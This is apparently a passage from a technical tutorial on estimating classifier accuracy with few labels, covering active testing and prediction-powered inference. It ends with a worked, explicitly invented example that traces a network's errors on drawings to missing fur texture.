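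Suppose a quarter of 5,000 drawings are pencil sketches, and the network is wrong on 68% of these and 4% of the rest, so its overall error is 20%. If the company labels 100 pencil sketches and 100 other drawings, it finds about 72 errors, or 36%. Weighting each group by its share of the drawings corrects this, since 0.25 × 68 + 0.75 × 4 = 20%. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.7 points on either side, and a random sample would need about 455 labels to match it. If the company is wrong to suspect pencil sketches and the network errs on 20% of both groups, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but the 200 labels are only as precise as 160 random ones.

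Active testing extends this to single inputs. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the label of each target input. To estimate accuracy, they draw inputs with a probability proportional to one minus the surrogate's probability for the class that the network predicted. If the network calls two drawings dogs and the surrogate gives "dog" a probability of .30 for one and .95 for the other, the first is 14 times as likely to be chosen. The estimate is

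$$\widehat{\text{err}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\mathbb{1}[f(x_{i_m})\neq y_{i_m}],\qquad v_m=1+(u_m-1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of target inputs, $M$ is the number of labels, and $i_m$ is the input picked at step $m$. The ratio $u_m$ is the probability of picking $i_m$ in a random draw from the inputs still unlabelled, divided by the probability of picking it under active testing. When $M$ is much smaller than $N$, the weight $v_m$ is close to $u_m$. In the pencil example, each sketch was twice as likely to be picked as under random sampling, so it gets a weight of 0.5, while the other drawings get 1.5. The estimate is again (68 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.5)/200 = 20%.

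Kossen and colleagues used surrogates made of several networks and needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Most of these tests estimated the tested network's average loss, but the saving was similar for accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The result depends on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues picked inputs by the network's own uncertainty, evaluating a ResNet trained on 250 Fashion-MNIST images took more labels than with random sampling. This method rarely selects inputs on which the network is confidently wrong, and when it does, those errors get very large weights. Kossen and colleagues therefore give every input a minimum probability of selection. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that test, probably because its mistakes differ from the network's.

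Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that active testing was less precise than random labelling on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They suspect that their surrogate, a small network on top of CLIP features, tracked the losses poorly. Without a good surrogate, a company can't assume that active testing will reduce the number of labels it needs. Neither study tested networks on shifted images.

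For large language models, the surrogate itself can take a lot of compute. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test, and that one can choose which inputs to label without running the tested model on all of them.

### Combining labels with predictions

The company also has thousands of drawings that it will never label, and cheap guesses about them. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses labels to correct the average of such guesses. Let $g(x)$ be a guess at whether the network is right on $x$, such as 1 if a vision-language model names the same object and 0 if not. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the network really is right on labelled drawing $i$. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled drawings, the estimate is

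$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g(\tilde x_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_i-\lambda\,g(x_i)\big)$$

The original version sets $\lambda$ to 1, which can give a wider interval than the labels alone when the guesses are bad. *PPI++* (2023) instead chooses $\lambda$ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible.

Suppose the network is right on 160 of 200 labelled drawings, and the vision-language model matches the network's prediction on 76% of these and 78% of the unlabelled drawings. The labelled sample was probably slightly harder than average, so the accuracy estimate should go up from 80%. It becomes 80 + 78 − 76 = 82% with $\lambda = 1$, and 81.1% with $\lambda = 0.56$.

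*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that if the guesses have a correlation $\rho$ with the truth and there are many unlabelled inputs, the required number of labels falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. Suppose the vision-language model agrees with the network on 90% of its correct predictions and 30% of its wrong ones. At an accuracy of 80%, $\rho^2$ is 0.34, so 200 labels give the precision of about 300, and the half-width of the 95% interval shrinks from 5.5 to 4.5 points. With $\lambda$ = 1, the required number of labels would fall by only 13%.

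The labelled and unlabelled inputs must come from the same distribution, so the labelled examples must be drawings. If the company used its validation photographs instead, with the network's confidence as the guess and $\lambda$ = 1, the prediction-powered formula would become difference of confidences (DoC). DoC is correct only if the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same for drawings as for photographs.

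With few labels, using the guesses can make the estimate worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the tuned version beats the labels alone only if the correlation between guesses and labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, intervals from 20 labels contained the truth only 87% of the time, because the same labels were used to set $\lambda$ and to measure the uncertainty. Cross-fitting fixes this by setting $\lambda$ on one half of the labels for use on the other, then swapping the halves, but it raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 200.

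Adding predictions to the labels can make the interval much shorter or slightly longer, depending on how good the predictor is. In a simulation with 200 labels and 2,000 data points, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found an average interval length of 1.15 for the labels alone, 0.45 with an ideal predictor and 1.22 with a poor one.

To compare two networks, the company needs more than a good estimate of each one's accuracy. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems and showed that how much human annotation is saved depends on how well the automatic scores track the difference between two systems on the same input. Scoring both systems on the same inputs was also generally more efficient than using separate inputs, so the company should label one set of drawings for both networks.

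Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine the two approaches. They label inputs where the guess is likely to be furthest from the truth, and correct the estimate for both the selection and the errors in the guesses. With up to 500 labels, CLIP's guesses and $\lambda$ = 0.5, their method estimated the loss on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet more precisely than random labelling or active testing. With $\lambda$ = 1, it was no better than random labelling on Tiny-ImageNet. They also derive confidence intervals that are valid for large samples, which earlier work on active testing lacked.

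### A diagnosis from alarm to cause

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company has 5,000 validation photographs, on which its network is 90% accurate, and 5,000 unlabelled drawings.

It first runs D3M on 200 drawings. The highest disagreement rate is 0.58, which almost none of the validation batches reached, so D3M raises an alarm. ATC then estimates that accuracy on the drawings is 78%.

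Next, the company searches the validation photographs for slices and finds one of animals in silhouette. A vision-language model finds all 150 such photographs, and the network classifies 93 of them (62%) correctly. Silhouettes hide the fur, so the network may rely on fur texture. The vision-language model finds no visible fur texture in 2,000 of the 5,000 drawings, mostly unshaded pencil sketches. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the drawings gives an estimated accuracy of 0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 91% = 79%, which seems to confirm ATC's figure.

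The company labels 200 random drawings, and the network is right on 128, an accuracy of 64% with an interval from 57% to 71%. Both estimates were therefore too high. Their agreement did not show that they were right, because both assumed that the network would behave on drawings much as it does on photographs. The network is also wrong on 11 of the 50 labelled drawings where its confidence is above .90, so staff stop accepting confident predictions without checking them.

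The network was right on 32 of the 80 unshaded sketches in this sample and on 96 of the 120 other drawings. The company checks this gap on fresh data by labelling 60 more unshaded sketches and 40 more other drawings. The network is right on 25 of the sketches and 33 of the other drawings. Its raw accuracy is 58%, but the company deliberately oversampled unshaded sketches, and weighting the groups by their shares gives 66%.

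The sketches might be hard for a reason other than missing texture. Harder classes are not the reason, because the sketches show much the same mix of classes as the other drawings. To test whether thin lines are the cause, an illustrator thickens the lines in copies of the 60 sketches, and the network gets 27 right instead of 25. Missing colour is harder to rule out, because photographs of animals have both fur texture and fur colour, and unshaded sketches have neither. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that if two features always occur together in the data, one can't tell which of them a model uses. The illustrator therefore adds fur in grey strokes, which restores the texture without the colour, and the network gets 43 of the 60 right. When the illustrator instead adds equally dense strokes to the background, the network gets 26 right.

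Lee and colleagues say that a claim about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The explanation here is falsifiable because it would have been refuted if the grey strokes had left the accuracy unchanged. To check that the result is reproducible, a second illustrator repeats the test on other sketches, and the accuracy rises by a similar amount. If the explanation is right, texture should matter in photographs too, so the company collects 80 photographs of hairless or closely clipped animals. The network classifies 45 of them (56%) correctly, compared with 90% of the validation photographs.

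The company can now say that missing fur texture causes many of the errors. Restoring the texture raised accuracy on the unshaded sketches by 30 points. These sketches make up 40% of the drawings, so the missing texture accounts for about 12 of the roughly 25 points lost. The company hasn't yet explained the other 13 or so.
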